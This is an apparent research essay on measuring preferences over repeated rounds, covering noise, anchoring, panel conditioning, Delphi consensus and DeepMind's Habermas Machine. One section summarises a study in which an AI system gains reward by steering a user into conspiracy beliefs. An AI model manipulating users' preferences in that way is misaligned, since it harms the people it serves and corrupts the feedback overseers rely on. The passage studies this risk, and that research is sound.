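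A change in noise can still look like a change in opinion. If the people in the example became tired and their stability fell to 75%, the share choosing A would drop from 57% to 55%, even though no one's usual answer had changed.

### Repeats in AI feedback

Boerstler and colleagues point out that surveys collecting moral preferences for AI systems almost always ask participants only once. Some recent projects have asked participants again and published the results. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of AI responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one response in each pair drew on stored information about the person. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response 68% of the time.

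Random variation alone could produce that figure. By the noise-floor calculation, people who give their usual answer 80% of the time would match their own earlier answers 68% of the time on average. Some disagreements may also be milder than a reversal, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time.

Agreement was 74% where the person had first called a response "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers then used only the strong preferences for their reward model. With so few pairs, this gap could be due to chance, but it fits the kidney results, where close decisions were also the least stable.

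*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of antithesis in research papers, provides another small test. Its two annotators labelled, among other things, whether examples were annoying. On 80 hidden repeats, one annotator kept 61 of the original labels and the other kept 67. This second annotator also called 5.6% of items from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day. Within each batch the rate was flat. Independent random errors would rarely produce this pattern, and it seems more likely that the annotator applied a new standard on the second day. The repeats can't confirm this, since only two of this annotator's repeated labels changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way.

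People seem steadier when they judge something closer to a matter of fact. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were and later saw some of the pairs again in reverse order. The researchers report that the ratings were highly stable.

### Stable values and noisy answers

Economists often assume that people have stable preferences and report them with some error. The kidney results fit this view fairly well. Errors often change the choice when the two patients' scores are close, but rarely when the scores are far apart.

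Boerstler and colleagues found one result that seems to count against the idea that people have stable values. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs on average. For simulated respondents who always followed one fixed series of rules, the figure was 88.6%. The researchers took the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next.

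The gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulated respondents never made errors. If someone with fixed weights sometimes wavered on close choices, each session's model would learn from different errors, which would also reduce the agreement. A fairer comparison would use simulated respondents who have fixed weights but waver as much as the real participants.

The researchers were also surprised that models of two different people agreed on 73.4% of pairs, only six points less than two models of the same person. But they trained the models of different people on all of each person's sessions, and the models of the same person on one session each. The extra data makes the models of different people more reliable, so the gap between how often people agree with themselves and how often they agree with others is probably wider than six points.

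In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, active learning coped much better with errors in answers than with shifting weights, so it matters whether people's weights vary or only their answers.

### Values discovered through practice

The economist Charles Plott proposed that people have preferences but need practice to find out what they are. According to this "discovered preference hypothesis", first answers to an unfamiliar question are impulsive and easily swayed. With experience, feedback and a reason to take care, people settle on answers that reflect what they want. Early and late answers may therefore differ even though the preference was there all along, and the late answers deserve more weight.

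Practice changes how people annotate. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled attempts at social influence in two rounds, with training and practice in between. They became faster and more confident, and noticed more of the influencer's intentions, the possible consequences and the target's reactions. This supports the idea that people learn to see more in a stimulus, but it does not show that they were uncovering a preference they already had, because the task was to recognise something in a text.

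A stricter test is whether irrelevant influences wear off. If people have stable values and two groups start with different answers for an arbitrary reason, their answers should converge with practice. In the best-known experiments, they did not.

### Coherent arbitrariness

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy each product for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked what was the most they would pay. The digits are effectively random, yet students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. This is an anchoring effect, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just considered.

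The students' relative valuations were much steadier. More than 95% of them valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball, whatever their number. Ariely and colleagues called the combination coherent arbitrariness. They proposed that people start with only a range of acceptable values. The first answer within that range is largely arbitrary, but people remember it and keep later answers consistent with it.

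To test whether practice helps, the researchers asked 132 people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Everyone heard a sample first, so they knew what it was like. Some people first considered a payment of 10 cents, and others considered 50 cents. Over nine trials with sounds of different lengths, the 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group asked for 60. Both groups wanted more for longer sounds, but their prices did not converge.

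The two groups' bids didn't converge in auctions either. In another experiment, people bid against each other in groups of six to eight for the chance to be paid to hear the noise. Bids became more alike within most auctions, but each auction settled near its own arbitrary level. Growing agreement among bidders therefore doesn't prove that they have discovered what they really want.

These results count against the discovery view but aren't decisive. Nine trials in 25 minutes give people little time to learn, and a defender of Plott could reply that they would learn more from choices whose consequences they live with.

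Another of the noise experiments is directly relevant to anchor items. Ninety students set prices for sounds lasting 100, 300 and 600 seconds, some in increasing order and some in decreasing order, so both groups priced the 300-second sound second. Those who had just priced the shorter sound asked for $5.56 on average, and those who had just priced the longer one asked for $3.65. Both groups adjusted sensibly from their first price, but those first prices had been fairly close, at $3.78 for 100 seconds and $5.16 for 600, because neither group had much idea what any of the sounds was worth. If these had been two rounds of a study, the answers to the repeated question would have shown a large change in values that was due to the question before it.

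The first payment people considered also had a lasting effect. In an experiment with three different noises, one group considered payments of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and another considered them in reverse order. By the third noise both groups had seen all three numbers, but the group that started with 90 cents still asked for more (63 cents against 45), even though it had just considered the lowest payment.

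#### Later tests

Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated the nine-trial noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The group with the higher anchor asked for 29% more than the group with the lower one, a gap that could have been due to chance. In the original study, the gap was 50%. The gap in Bologna disappeared when they removed the 100-cent cap that the original study had applied to answers. The original data were lost, so they could not compare the two sets of answers in detail.

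In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a reply on the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2013) argued that the new experiment was too imprecise to distinguish a sizable effect from none. Nearly half of the Bologna students' prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to reduce them. The three also reported that Simonsohn repeats the social security experiment in class every year, and that another team had replicated it with real purchases. Maniadis and colleagues had themselves warned against relying on their single small experiment.

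*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a later meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large overall effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which stayed large after a correction for the tendency to publish positive findings. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number or when people had a financial incentive. The 2003 experiments were striking because they found an effect under those conditions, so the claim that any stray number can set people's values now looks too strong. There is good evidence for the broader claim that a number people have just considered can shift their answers.

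People in repeated studies rarely see random numbers. They may see their own previous rating, or the group's average in a Delphi study, and they have good reason to treat it as informative. Anchoring is therefore a bigger concern in these studies than the weak results for random numbers suggest. Comparisons are probably less vulnerable to anchoring than ratings or prices. In the 2003 experiments, anchors changed how much money people wanted for hearing the noise, but had no detectable effect on how they ranked its annoyance against events such as missing a bus.

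### Preferences constructed by the question

Drawing on experiments that began in the 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the way of asking helps determine the result. In their best-known demonstration, people often choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet. This happens because people focus more on the odds when choosing and more on the money when setting a price.

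Ariely and colleagues describe a similar reversal in how people judge political candidates. One candidate would bring 1,000 jobs to a district, and the other would bring 5,000 but had been convicted of drunk driving. People who saw the candidates separately favoured the first. People who saw them side by side favoured the second, because the comparison showed how large the difference in jobs was. An AI developer who replaced ratings of single responses with comparisons of pairs might see the same kind of reversal.

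But such a reversal doesn't prove that people had no values beforehand. They may have cared about jobs all along but had no way to tell whether 1,000 was a lot. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec make a stronger claim in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, reporting three studies in which some people had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

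The views lead to different predictions for the next round:

| View | When the same stimuli return | When the stimuli change |
|---|---|---|
| Stable values, noisy answers | Answers vary randomly around the same average | Earlier scores predict the new choices, apart from random error |
| Values discovered through practice | Answers settle down and irrelevant influences fade | Answers to unfamiliar stimuli are unsettled again until people gain experience |
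| Coherent arbitrariness | People stay close to their first answers | Answers differ sensibly from one stimulus to another, but their overall level depends on where people started |
| Constructed preferences | Answers stay similar if the format and context do | A new format or context can reverse a preference |

The evidence doesn't favour a single row. Ariely and colleagues' idea of a range suggests how several could be partly right. If an option falls clearly outside the range a person finds acceptable, the choice is easy and no reasonable wording will change it. The uncontroversial kidney pairs, with their 99% stability, are an example. Inside the range, the person's values don't determine the answer, and noise, wording or an earlier answer can decide it. Rounds of questions can therefore find stable values in clear cases, but in close cases a precise score may reflect the questionnaire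 as much as the person's values.

Repeating a question can't by itself show whether answers change because of noise or because people construct their values as they answer. Boerstler and colleagues randomised the order of the features, so if the first feature listed swayed people each time, their answers would appear to switch at random. To tell the two apart, researchers need to deliberately vary how they ask the question and check whether the answers change accordingly.

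### Does taking part change the answers?

Taking part in one round may also affect people's answers in the next, an effect survey researchers call panel conditioning. *From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) reports on four waves of interviews with the same people about AI in museums, held between 2023 and 2026. It warns that the yearly interviews may have made participants pay more attention to AI, or rehearse a story about how their views had developed.

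The same study shows why panel conditioning is hard to measure. The panel shrank from 23 people to 19, and the dropouts included its only two collection researchers, one of whom had strongly resisted AI. The group could therefore seem less resistant even if nobody who remained had changed their mind.

Researchers usually test for panel conditioning by comparing the existing panel's answers with those of a fresh sample. *Identifying Panel Conditioning with Refreshment Samples* (Okubo, 2026) works out what this comparison can establish when people also drop out. Suppose 80 members of a 100-person panel remain in the second round, and 60% of them say AI worries them, compared with 50% of a fresh sample from the same population. Taking part seems to have raised the share who are worried by 10 percentage points.

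That conclusion assumes that the 20 dropouts were typical. If nobody had been interviewed before, about 50 of the original 100 would have said they were worried. If all 20 dropouts were among those 50, only 30 of the remaining 80 (37.5%) would have been worried anyway, so taking part raised the figure by 22.5 points. If none were, 50 of the 80 (62.5%) would have been worried, so taking part lowered the figure by 2.5 points. The effect could be anywhere in that range, and larger samples wouldn't narrow it. With no dropouts, the estimate of 10 points would be right, apart from sampling error.

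To get a single figure, researchers often compare panel members who stayed with members of the fresh sample who later stay too. This works if the same kinds of people drop out of both groups. Okubo cites a 1970 proof that this comparison can fail when people's chance of responding depends on the trait under study and changes between interviews. In official surveys, people in their first interview give systematically different answers from people in later ones, but how much of the difference is due to dropout remains unclear. One analysis attributed more than a third of the gap's growth after 1993 to nonresponse.

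Recruiting new people at several dates helps, but *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026), a companion paper, shows that such data don't fully determine how the effect grows with time in the panel. Someone's years in the panel equal the current year minus the year they joined, so a steady yearly effect of taking part can look the same as a trend in the whole population combined with a difference between earlier and later recruits.

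#### Conditioning in annotation work

Annotators answer hundreds of questions in a row, so each item is part of the context for the next. Even the order of two questions about a single item can change the answers. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it came second.

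Neighbouring items can have a similar effect. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were and later scored some again. One annotator noticed that after several very subjective texts in a row, the next seemed more objective and got a lower score than it otherwise would have. This is one person's impression, but the paper cites similar order effects in ratings of emotion, product reviews and hate speech. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so such effects would appear in the results as disagreement between annotators.

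Questions about the annotators themselves can also change their judgments. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people reflected on their lived experience as part of the task and 44 did not. The people who reflected gave higher harm ratings, averaging 3.12 compared with 2.78, and differed from the others in which group they thought a text targeted. A project that added such questions in its second round might conclude that people had become more sensitive to harm. It's not obvious which ratings are better, because someone who has just thought about their experience may overreact or may notice a harm that others miss.

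People may also answer out of habit. According to *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators took a median of about 20 seconds per tweet in training but under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. They also gave the same label more times in a row. Both changes could mean that they had stopped thinking about each tweet. But they spent about as long on the tweets they agreed on as on those they disagreed on, so speed alone was a poor sign of quality. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, the annotators who got faster also noticed more than before, so people can speed up because they have become better at the task.

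### Values that an AI system can change

When an annotator's standards shift because of the order of the tweets, most researchers would call it a measurement error and try to remove it. A change in what people want is different if the AI system they are judging caused it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse what such a system should aim for.

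The variable θₜ represents a person's preferences and beliefs at time t, and the reward function R_θₜ gives the value that the person then assigns to the system's action. In ordinary training, the reward function stays fixed. In this model, the system's actions can change θ, so the same action may be worth different amounts to the person before and after the change.

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. At first Bob hates this and would value it at −100. But seeing the material turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further dose at +100. If the system scores every action by what Bob wants at that moment, n doses are worth

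−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

Three doses are worth 100 in total, and ten are worth 800. If leaving Bob alone is worth nothing, a system that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare this objective to that of recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Using Bob's original preferences throughout would protect him in this case. But if Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the developers measured his preferences, the system would aim to keep him that way, and would try to win him back if he later changed his mind. Judging everything by Bob's final preferences is riskier, because this objective ignores his initial objections and converting him raises the system's reward after a single step. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this objective, since people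 judge a response after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best according to all the preferences a person could come to have. Bob's situation is ambiguous because his original self wants the system never to show him the material, while his later self wants it always to show him the material. Most people would side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could apply to someone who dreads exercise, takes it up after an app encourages them, and comes to love it. Many people would then side with the later self. Since the numbers are the same in both cases, people must be judging by something else, such as whether the system deceived the person or whether the new life is better.

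This is why the question of whose values count is normative. Even if a perfect study established that Bob's values changed and that the system caused the change, it couldn't determine whether the system should serve the earlier Bob or the later one.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found flaws in all of them. Their most cautious proposal allows the system to act only if each of the person's possible selves would be at least as well off as if it had done nothing. This rules out converting Bob. But any possible self can block an action, so in some cases, including Bob's, the system may do nothing at all. A tutor or therapy chatbot under this rule might be unable to do much of what people use it for. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a general theory of which self to serve.

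Collecting fresh feedback does not solve the problem either. Once the system has led Bob to become a conspiracy theorist, he will sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories in every later round, so a developer who keeps asking him what he wants will not learn from his answers that the system has led him astray.

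## What does growing agreement show in Delphi studies and mediated deliberation?

The organisers of a Delphi study try to change people's answers between rounds by showing panellists what everyone else said and asking them to think again. Agreement usually grows, and many studies report this growth as a main result, but it can have several causes. Panellists may read a good argument or simply follow the majority. The organisers may have reworded or removed the statements that caused disagreement, and some dissenters may have left the panel.

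### How the method works

Researchers at RAND, a US research organisation, began developing the Delphi method in the late 1940s. In an experiment that Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963, seven experts took the part of a Soviet planner and estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The aim was to get "the most reliable opinion consensus" from the group. Answers are anonymous, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague or defend an earlier answer in public.

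*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of Delphi with four questionnaires. After the panel's first estimates, the organisers work out the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the answers, and ask anyone outside it to defend their answer or reconsider. If the middle half of a panel expects a new technology to arrive in 10 to 20 years, someone who said 40 has to write a justification or move closer to the others, while someone who said 15 does not have to explain their answer. This can bring out information that only one person has, but it also makes dissent more work than agreement. Dalkey reported in 1968 that opinions converged markedly in most of RAND's exercises, with the spread narrowing each round.

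Linstone and Turoff (1975), in *The Delphi Method*, define the method more loosely, as a way of structuring communication so that a group can deal with a complex problem. On their definition, panellists need some feedback, a chance to revise their views and some anonymity, but they don't need to reach agreement.

### Agreement and stability

Agreement is how closely panelists' answers match each other, while stability is how closely their answers match those they gave in earlier rounds. A panel can be stable without agreeing, for example if it splits evenly in every round.

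Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, proposed using the stability of answers to decide when to stop running rounds. They compare the distribution of answers in consecutive rounds and calculate the smallest number of people who must have changed their answers. If a panel of 20 splits 10–10 in one round and 12–8 in the next, at least two people, or 10% of the panel, have changed their answers. Anything under 15% counts as stable. In their experiment, students of transport planning rated nine planning goals, and the ratings of eight goals had settled by the third round.

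This rule lets a study end while participants still clearly disagree, but it measures change in the group rather than in its members. If all 10 supporters and all 10 opponents switched sides, the split would still be 10–10 and the measured change would be zero.

Holey, Feeley and colleagues (2007), in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus*, tracked individuals instead. Twelve healthcare students rated eight statements about teamwork over three rounds and ranked them by importance. The researchers compared the students' rankings in different rounds using kappa, a statistic that equals 1 when the rankings match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. The average kappa across the eight statements rose from 0.57 between the first two rounds to 0.66 between the last two, so the students' rankings became slightly more stable.

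The group ranked the same statement as most important in every round, yet that statement had the lowest kappa between the first two rounds, at 0.31. Individual students evidently changed its rank while the group's ranking of it stayed the same. Kappa may exaggerate these changes, because it tends to be low when most people give similar ranks and chance alone would produce many matches.

The same study shows how panellists' absence can raise the percentage who agree. On one statement, seven of 12 panellists agreed in the first round (58%), seven of 10 in the second (70%) and seven of 12 in the third (58%). The two students who missed the second round both disagreed with the statement when they returned for the third.

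### Following reasons or following the majority

Panellists usually receive other people's reasons and the group's ratings together, so it is hard to tell which one changed an answer. Mulgrave and Ducanis, also writing in Linstone and Turoff's collection, showed 98 graduate students, most of them schoolteachers, only the group's median, the interquartile range and their own earlier answer. Some questions were about facts, such as the number of farms in the United States, and others were about what Americans' values would be in 1980 and what they should be.

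Many students changed their answers, although nobody had given them an argument. Those who scored high on a test of dogmatism changed more often than the least dogmatic ones, although Mulgrave and Ducanis had expected them to resist. The researchers suggested that dogmatic people look for an authority and that the group median served as one. In the second round, the dogmatic students held more firmly to their answers on subjects where they counted as experts. These included what values should be, on which the researchers counted everyone as an expert.

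False feedback is a stronger test. In a 1971 study of goals for a school of education, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant told participants that the group had rated a goal highly when it had actually rated it below average. Participants then rated the goal well above average. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer also gave their planning students false group ratings, and the students moved towards them. In both studies, agreement grew around a view the group had not held.

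A teacher can sensibly follow the group, since her colleagues may have seen something she missed. But an outsider who saw only the final ratings would think the group had recognised the goal's importance for itself.

False background information can also produce agreement. In 1936, the psychologist Douglas McGregor asked people to estimate the membership of the US Communist Party. One group of 246 estimated it first with no information and later with past membership figures that were five times too high. Another group of 376 received the correct figures.

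| Information about past membership | Middle half of the estimates | Share estimating 150,000–200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 7% |
| Correct figures | 33,000 to 38,000 | 0.3% |
| False figures | 160,000 to 180,000 | 76% |

The false figures shrank the range of the middle half of answers from 900,000 to 20,000. The exercise would have been a great success if judged by convergence, but it shows that people can agree closely because they share the same mistake. It provides little evidence about conformity, because McGregor's participants were responding to supposed facts rather than to each other.

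### Sackman's critique

In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) used McGregor's results in a long attack on the Delphi method. He argued that Delphi studies produce group suggestion and present it as consensus. He compared them to an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a dark room watched a stationary point of light that seemed to move. Their estimates of the movement differed widely when they were alone, but converged within about three sessions once they could hear each other's.

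Sackman also suspected that some holdouts give in to avoid another tedious round. He had taken part in Delphi studies himself and timed his answers. He finished a 207-question Bell Canada questionnaire about future home communication services in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds per question. He argued that panellists who answer complicated questions this quickly give stereotyped reactions rather than forecasts. They would also have little reason to defend such answers against a majority.

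Sackman argued that once the organisers attach the group's ratings and comments to a statement, it becomes "literally a different item", so the percentages before and after are not comparable. He is right that the stimulus has changed even if the wording hasn't, but the comparison can still be useful. If the same people rate the same wording before and after feedback, the difference estimates the combined effect of the feedback and of being asked twice. It doesn't show how their views would have changed without the feedback.

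Sackman concluded that institutions should stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it experimentally. He acknowledged that he had given reasons to suspect that most Delphi results were wrong, but had not shown that they were. Peter Goldschmidt, a defender of the method, replied in 1975 that many Delphi studies were badly done, but that critics should not confuse bad applications with the method itself.

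The defenders also had evidence from RAND's experiments, reported in *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969), where anonymous feedback made group estimates more accurate more often than not. This weakens the comparison with Sherif's light experiment, because panellists who know different things about a subject can correct each other's errors, while Sherif's participants had nothing to learn from each other.

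Dalkey could measure accuracy because his questions had answers he could look up. A panel that ranks the goals of a school, or judges how much risk society should accept, has no such answers. If its members come to agree, they may have learned from each other, or they may have drifted towards whichever view had more support at the start. The accuracy of Delphi estimates on factual questions therefore gives only limited support to using the method for values.

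### What selection does to the average

Changes to the list of statements can raise or lower agreement even if every panellist gives exactly the same answers as before. Suppose that a panel rates five statements, and that 90%, 85%, 75%, 60% and 40% of its members agree with them. The average is 70%. The next round's average depends on which statements the organisers keep:

| Rule for the next round | Statements rated again | Average agreement |
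|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 90, 85, 75, 60, 40 | 70% |
| Drop the two least popular | 90, 85, 75 | 83% |
| Retire the three with at least 75% agreement | 60, 40 | 50% |

The panel looks more united if the organisers drop unpopular statements and more divided if they drop the agreed ones, though in the second case they would probably report that it had settled three statements out of five. Both rules are common and sensible ways to shorten a questionnaire.

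Retiring agreed statements has a further effect. The number of settled statements can only go up, because the panel never gets a chance to withdraw its agreement. Suppose that a statement passes if at least 15 of 20 panellists agree, and that each panellist has a 70% chance of agreeing whenever asked. The statement then passes in any single round 42% of the time. If the organisers ask up to three times and stop as soon as it passes, the chance rises to

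1 − (1 − 0.42)³ ≈ 80%

Support for the statement is the same in every round. Real panellists tend to repeat their earlier answers, so the effect is usually smaller than this, but some statements will pass because the answers happened to be more favourable in the round when the organisers asked.

### Panels that rate only the unsettled items

Baffour-Awuah, Pearson and colleagues (2022), in *Safety, efficacy and delivery of isometric resistance training as an adjunct therapy*, asked experts about using static muscle exercises, such as squeezing a handgrip, to lower blood pressure. The panel rated 50 statements and agreed on 26, which the organisers retired. They reworded 22 of the other 24 and asked again. This time the panel agreed on 10.

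The experts agreed on 52% of the statements in the first round and 42% of those they rated in the second, while the total share agreed rose from 52% to 72%. Neither trend shows how the experts' opinions changed, because they never rated the 26 agreed statements again and only two statements came back with the same wording. The panel also shrank from 13 people to 10.

The research team then discussed the 14 unsettled statements among themselves and accepted seven, using the panel's ratings, published evidence and their own experience. The paper describes all 43 accepted statements as having reached expert consensus, but the consensus on these seven was the research team's, since fewer than 75% of the panel had agreed with them.

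A Delphi study on mental health care for young people shows that feedback can change when the list of items changes between rounds. In *How to make mental health services more youth-friendly?*, Wittevrongel, van Winkel and colleagues (2023) used one panel of young adults and parents and another of professionals. Both panels agreed on the importance of 25 items in the first round, 15 more in the second and seven more in the third. The organisers removed items from the questionnaire once the two panels together had reached agreement. After the first round, they also reworded 15 items and added 12.

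In the second round, panellists saw the median rating of their own panel. In the third, they saw the median for both panels combined, because the researchers now wanted to encourage consensus. A professional who had agreed with other professionals might have learned only then that young adults disagreed. The last seven agreements could reflect respect for the other panel's experience, pressure from a larger majority, or another chance to reconsider.

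### Adding items and losing panellists

In some studies, we can rule out the removal of unpopular questions as the reason agreement rose. LaGrappe, Taft and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a comprehensive measure of reproductive coercion and abuse*, asked an international panel to rate draft survey questions about people who try to control someone else's decisions on pregnancy. Average agreement rose from 76% in the first round to 81% in the second and 82% in the third. The organisers reworded questions between rounds but removed none until after the third.

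They did add 12 questions that panellists had suggested, which took the list from 62 questions to 74. If agreement on the original 62 had stayed at 76%, the average for the new ones would have had to be

(74 × 81 − 62 × 76) / 12 ≈ 107%

This is impossible, so the new questions can't account for the whole rise to 81%.

Dropouts could raise the average agreement in a panel this small even if nobody changed their mind. The panel went from 28 people to 23 and then 20. Suppose that five people left after the first round and that they had agreed with only 53% of the questions. Their departure alone would raise the average from 76% to 81%. The real changes in membership were more complicated, because a couple of people missed the first round and joined later.

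LaGrappe and colleagues also tested whether each person's answers changed between consecutive rounds. Between the first two rounds, ratings changed significantly on 13 items. Dropouts can't explain this, because the test included only people who answered both times. Some panellists must have changed their ratings, possibly because of the new wording. Between the last two rounds, ratings changed significantly on three items, which is no more than chance could produce across 74 items.

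The researchers describe the remaining items as stable, but a non-significant result is weak evidence of stability in a panel this small. If four of 20 panellists raise their rating and nobody lowers theirs, an exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.125, so the item would still count as stable.

### Panels that rate everything again

Denecke, May and Rivera Romero (2024), in *Potential of Large Language Models in Health Care*, kept items for the next round even if the panel had already agreed on them. Their experts answered open questions in April 2023, and the researchers turned the answers into items for two rounds of ratings in May and June. Between the rating rounds, they adapted seven items, added four and removed one duplicate. Most items stayed the same, so the researchers could compare each panellist's two ratings of the same statement. A statistical test found few significant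 changes. With only about 20 panellists, modest shifts could have gone unnoticed, but a large swing on many items is unlikely.

This study also shows that "agreement" can mean that experts gave similar ratings, whether or not they supported the statement. Denecke and colleagues counted an item as agreed if the middle half of the ratings lay within one point on a five-point scale. By that definition, the panel agreed on whether AI systems would offend patients' sensibilities, although only two of the 21 experts endorsed the statement that they would. Fifteen of the 21 saw a risk in the systems' lack of explainability, but that item counted as a disagreement because the ratings were more spread out.

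The clearest comparison between changed wording and changed opinion comes from *Pre- and Postoperative Voice Therapy for Benign Vocal Fold Lesions* (White, Carding and colleagues, 2025). In the first round, a panel of voice therapists rated 31 statements and agreed on 22. The researchers used the panel's comments to rewrite the other nine as 11 new statements, and the panel agreed on all 11 in the second round. In the third round, the therapists rated all 33 agreed statements again.

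On these repeated statements, the average rating rose from 4.44 to 4.49 on a five-point scale. Agreement rose on 21, fell on 10 and stayed at 100% on two. Ratings were already near the top of the scale, which left little room for a rise, but the contrast with the rewritten statements is still large. Agreement on the nine failed statements had ranged from 11% to 71%, and all their replacements passed the 75% threshold in one round.

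Some of the new statements were much weaker. The therapists had been rating whether each element was an integral part of the best treatment. One rewritten statement says that laryngeal manual therapy, in which the therapist applies pressure around the larynx, "can be a useful additional therapy tool" for some patients but is not currently a key component. A therapist who had rejected it as an essential part of treatment could accept this without changing their mind. The panel's comments may well have made the statement more accurate, and a clinical guideline should include the more accurate version. But the panel's agreement on the new statement is not evidence that the therapists came to value manual therapy more.

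New wording can also reveal a position that panellists could not express in answer to the original question. In Irene Anne Jillson's study of US drug policy, another chapter in Linstone and Turoff, panellists judged whether various policies should be adopted. In the first round, 42% thought marijuana should be legalised. In the second, support for legalisation fell to 32%, but 81% supported a new proposal to decriminalise personal use. If the organisers had replaced the old proposal with the new one, support for a more liberal law would have appeared to nearly double, from 42% to 81%.

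Jillson avoided this mistake by comparing only items that appeared in both rounds, and found no major shifts. Even the 10-point fall on legalisation, about four people in a panel of 39, is hard to interpret. Some panellists might have become more cautious about marijuana, while others might have supported legalisation only because the first questionnaire offered no milder reform.

### The Habermas Machine

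The voice therapy researchers searched by hand for wording that a divided panel would accept. An AI system can do this much faster and try many more drafts. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described such a system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people can reach agreement through fair discussion.

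In this system, each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts several statements from these opinions that the group might endorse. A separate reward model predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election and shows the group the top drafts. Members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner. The language model uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members vote again.

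Like a Delphi study, this process collects people's opinions separately, returns a summary and invites them to respond. But a Delphi panel usually sees figures showing the spread of its answers, while members of these groups see a text that the system chose because it predicted they would like it.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one comparison, participants preferred the AI system's statement to that of a human mediator who had read the same opinions 56% of the time, a gap of only 0.24 in Bradley–Terry scores. The human mediators were other participants with a financial incentive to write a good statement, so the result doesn't show that the system would beat a professional mediator. Participants also rated the AI's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased.

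After the discussions, the groups were less divided, and the researchers' measure of agreement had risen by about eight percentage points on average. Tessler compared this to four people in 100 switching sides, which would turn a 50–50 split into 54–46. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population.

### Shared values or acceptable wording?

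Suppose three members of a group of five want to lower the voting age and two don't. All five might endorse the statement "Young people should have more say in decisions that affect them, and schools should prepare them for it." Supporters can read it as a step towards votes at 16, and opponents can read it as an alternative to that. The group would then be unanimous on the statement but still split 3–2 on the voting age.

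Producing more drafts makes such an outcome more likely. If any one draft has a 10% chance of satisfying all five members, the chance that at least one of 16 independent drafts will do so is

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

The group's values are the same whether the system writes one draft or 16, so high endorsement of the winning statement partly reflects how many drafts the system wrote.

The Habermas Machine study addresses part of this objection well. Participants judged the group statements and also gave their position on the original question before and after the discussion. The eight-point rise comes from these repeated questions, which served as anchor items. Because their wording stayed the same, skilful wording of the group statement can't directly explain the rise, and some people must have answered differently after the discussion.

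It is less clear why they did so. The summary they read of other people's arguments may have persuaded them. They had also just learned what the group was willing to endorse, and the false-feedback experiments show that people may move towards a reported group view even if it is false. However, participants did not always move towards the majority, which suggests that conformity is not the whole explanation. Panel conditioning is also possible, since participants had already written out their opinions.

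Some evidence also suggests that the statements contain more than pleasant generalities. In an earlier DeepMind study, *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Michiel Bakker and colleagues secretly withheld some members' opinions from the model that wrote the group's statement. The excluded members were more likely to reject it. If the model's statements had been vague enough for anyone to accept, leaving out a few opinions should have made little difference. Tessler and colleagues analysed the text of the Habermas Machine's statements and found that successful ones kept to the majority's position while including points from dissenters.

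A group statement can include a dissenter's point even if the group doesn't accept it. Melanie Garson, a conflict resolution specialist at University College London, warned when the study came out that some minorities may be too small to influence a group statement, even if the resulting decision affects them most. A lone dissenter in a group of five can at least write a criticism that the system will process, but the group may not include anyone from a minority that makes up one in 1,000 people.

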